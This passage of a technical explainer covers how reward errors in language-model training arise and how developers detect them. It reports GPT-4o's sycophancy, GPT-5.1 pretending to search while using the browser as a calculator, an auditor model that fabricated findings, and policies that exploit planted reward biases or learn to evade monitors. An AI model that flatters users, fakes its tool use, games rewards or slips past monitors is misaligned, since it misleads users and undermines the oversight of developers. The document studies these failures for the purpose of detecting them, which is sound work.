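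OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex, its coding agent. The cluster led investigators to the faulty signal, but removing that signal didn't reverse its effects on existing models and data.

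More serious behaviour can spread in a similar way. In 2025, Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in its own training environments then misbehaved on unrelated tasks, as Golechha, Black and Bloom recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

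OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither post gives figures for the effect of each change.

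Changing the weights on two signals can make the combined reward favor flattery, even if neither signal changes. Suppose a flattering version of an answer loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 2 on the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total by 0.4, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, flattery raises the total by 0.2, so training encourages it. An auditor who tested each signal separately would find the same biases before and after the change in weights, so the audit has to cover the combined reward.

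OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. None of them measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related issues. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. In A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. The measures in those tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was partly judging the update by the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the fault. OpenAI released the update based on these results and later called that the wrong decision.

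### Which errors get reported

GPT-5.1 had another fault, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". It used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (Williams, Raymond and Carroll, 2025) reports that a training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools, and that this behaviour made up most of GPT-5.1's deception after release.

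In a research case described by Anthropic, Rosu and Wang (2026, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They tried two rewards that scored each investigation on its own, and the auditor exploited both by learning to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same target was harder to exploit.

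Each of these failures has a short name, but that is weak evidence that most reward errors could be named so easily, because people report failures that they can notice and describe. One error that affects 1% of answers is as common as 1,000 unrelated errors combined that each affect one answer in 100,000. People would eventually name the single error and perhaps post about it publicly, while the others would look like ordinary mistakes. Case reports therefore show that concentrated errors occur and can spread, but not what share of all errors they account for.

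Recent disclosures reduce this selection slightly. Pearl (2026), in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*, reports that OpenAI published six more incidents in September 2026 under a new policy of disclosing misbehaviour before it has fully explained or fixed it. Separately that year, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded several models' written reasoning during training. It found no clear reduction in how well that reasoning reveals a model's intentions, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. This is a rare report of a reward fault without a visible symptom, but someone still had to notice the fault in the training process.

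### Tracking named attributes

The easiest way to monitor a policy is to measure attributes of its answers throughout training, such as length, use of lists, hedging, refusals and agreement with the user. The set of attributes should be broad, because correcting one bias can shift the policy towards another.

Averages only reveal a change after it has happened. The scores can give an earlier warning. Let $q$ be the share of answers to a prompt that have some attribute. Under the formula for the optimal policy given near the start, weakening the KL penalty, so that $t = 1/\beta$ rises, changes that share at the rate

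$$\frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big),$$

where the bracket is the difference in average score between the policy's answers with and without the attribute. A rare attribute grows slowly in absolute terms, but its proportional growth depends almost entirely on the score difference. If that difference stays equal to $\beta$, the odds of the attribute end up 2.7 times as high as in the reference model. The developer can measure the difference while the attribute is still too rare for users to notice. This is essentially the comparison OpenAI made for goblins, but OpenAI made it only after the word had spread.

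A positive difference shows the developer which attributes training will make more common, and people then have to judge whether those changes are desirable. It isn't proof of an error, since accurate answers should also score higher. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

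### Finding changes that nobody has named

A list of biases to check for would not have included goblins. The automated searches described earlier look for unlisted biases in a finished reward model. A developer can also compare two versions of the policy to see what has changed.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models by giving both models in each pair the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model described how the two answers to each prompt differed, software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis. Kempf and colleagues then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. The method found undocumented changes in style between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7%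 to 13.9%.

The method also works for fairly rare behaviour. In a model trained to give risky financial advice, it identified harmful advice even though the behaviour appeared in only 3.4% of the test comparisons. But it failed on a model trained to assume that the user is a woman, because that assumption almost never showed in the answers. It found side effects of the training instead, such as shorter answers.

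The same comparison should work on checkpoints, the copies of a policy that developers save during training. Rosu and Wang similarly summarised and clustered 81,000 transcripts to see how their auditor's strategy changed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models' internal features instead of their answers and recommends the method as a first step before rigorous validation.

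After release, developers can also use users' reactions to search for failures. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. The failures included promising to work in the background, which the model couldn't do, and repeatedly ending messages with the same offer of further help. This method depends on users becoming unhappy, so it is poorly suited to finding flattery, which many users enjoy.

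OpenAI has also tried to find failures before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next response. Language models then searched the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimated the rates of 20 known kinds. Applied in retrospect, the search would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released.

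The estimated rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2 because the simulation hadn't reproduced the production environment closely enough. Their analysis found that this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors, and that the change in users' prompts mattered less. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although they did better for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

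### Outliers in the reward model's hidden space

The reward model's own hidden state can also provide an alarm. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced a reward model that compresses each answer into a short vector $s$ before scoring it. Training encourages this vector to keep information that predicts people's preferences and to discard the rest. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, then measured how far each answer from the trained policy lies from the answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning. With $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as the mean and covariance of the earlier answers' vectors, the distance is

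$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance $D$ measures how far a new answer's vector lies from the mean of the earlier answers' vectors, and it counts a deviation as larger in directions where the earlier vectors hardly vary. If the earlier vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, so each new answer gets a p-value. The monitor flags answers with a p-value below 0.01 and tracks the share it flags. About 1% of ordinary answers would be flagged by chance, so a rising share suggests that the policy's answers are becoming less like the earlier ones.

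Miao and colleagues tested four language models on 15 datasets. The policy answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking had much larger distances than the rest. The method needs this special reward model because the pattern didn't appear in standard ones.

Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty during training, instead of the usual KL penalty. In most of their comparisons, GPT-4 preferred answers from the policies trained this way to answers from policies trained with ensembles of reward models.

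The alarm needs no list of attributes, but GPT-4 identified the hacked answers in the tests by looking for common patterns of reward hacking, so the tests give little evidence about unfamiliar ones. The alarm can also flag an answer that is unusual because it is better than anything the policy wrote before. It can miss small oddities too, since a single "goblin" in an otherwise normal answer might hardly move the vector. And the compression keeps whatever predicts the preference labels, so if the labels favour long answers for bad reasons, it will keep length.

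### A test with known biases

Monitors are hard to evaluate on real training runs because nobody knows exactly when the policy began to exploit the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, a test environment where they do know. The reward comes from a language model that judges answers against a written list of criteria. A second judge adds 0.5 points whenever an answer has one chosen feature, such as particular words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a set format.

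Qwen3-4B was trained on instruction-following and health questions, with one bias planted in the reward in each run. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight runs. In the other two, the feature that the bias rewarded may have been too rare for the policy to discover in time. The reference onset of exploitation is the step at which two measures have both passed set thresholds. One is the average gap between the biased and clean rewards, and the other is the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. These measures overlap heavily, because the average gap is half the share of all answers with the feature.

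The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before exploitation. It compares how often successful and unsuccessful answers had the feature, and a value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers. The last two columns give two monitors' estimates of when exploitation began.

| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio | Reference onset (step) | Detection agent | Fixed monitor |
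|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Health, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The policy generally found a bias sooner when the feature already accompanied good answers. This makes monitoring harder, because these biases are also the hardest to distinguish from real improvement. Once the policy began exploiting a bias, its speed depended more on how easily it could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format bias also spread most slowly.

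The fixed monitor reads outputs one training step at a time. It missed three of the six cases, and a version that was also given the scores missed the same three. A single answer with a blessing in it looks harmless, and the trend is visible only when outputs are compared over time. The detection agent is a language model with tools for searching and analysing the training log. It compares early and late outputs, forms a hypothesis about what changed, counts how often that feature appears, and narrows down when it began to spread. Its estimates of when the spread began were off by 20 steps on average.

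The agent works backwards from a log that already contains the late, obvious stage, which is easier than raising an alarm during training. All six test runs also contained exploitation, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

An independent benchmark may not reveal the damage either. On the instruction-following task, the policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without a planted bias. But on Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers, it scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge shares some of the preferences the policy had learned to exploit.

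### How many answers to check

A program can count a known word in every answer at almost no cost. Other failures, such as a false claim to have searched the web, require a person or a capable model to read each answer, so the developer has to take a sample. If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random answers is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance,

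$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If a failure occurs in one of 1,000 answers, about 3,000 random samples give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a slice where the failure is 20 times as common, about 150 samples give the same chance. One sighting is rarely enough to recognise a pattern, though. A 95% chance of at least ten sightings takes about 15,700 random answers, or 780 from the slice.

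Finding much rarer failures by random sampling requires a large sample. Williams and colleagues used about 700,000 responses and assumed that their search would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could expect to find behaviours that occur at least once per 35,000 responses. To find rarer ones, they suggest oversampling conversations where failures are likely, then correcting the estimated rates to account for the oversampling.

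High-scoring answers are a natural group to check during training. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a rare failure adds 1.5 standard deviations to an answer's score. Such failures will be about 20 times as common in the top 1% of scores as overall, so 150 answers from that group would probably include one. People can relabel these answers without seeing the scores, and the developer can add the corrected labels to the reward model's training data. This check misses good answers that score too low, but it can find overrated answers, which training is about to make more common.

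Another possible slice is the set of outputs on which reward models disagree. Judging by the results of Bukharin and colleagues, this slice should be more useful during training than before it, though it still misses errors that the reward models share.

A good slice also reduces the share of flags that are false alarms. If a judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, and one answer in 1,000 is a failure, only 9% of the flagged answers are real failures. In a slice where failures are 20 times as common, 67% are. But if that slice contains 1% of all answers, it holds only a fifth of the failures. The developer should therefore spend part of the budget on random answers, which can also reveal problems outside the slices already defined.

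Adding a monitor's output to the reward changes what the monitor can detect, because training then changes the behaviour it was built to catch. *hacktrace* (2026), which studies monitors for cheating on coding tasks, describes this as a feedback loop. InfoRM's distance has the same limitation. Once training penalises large distances, small distances no longer show that the policy is behaving well, since it may have learned to exploit the reward without producing outliers. A developer who trains against one monitor needs at least one other measure that is never used in the reward, such as blind human ratings of random answers.
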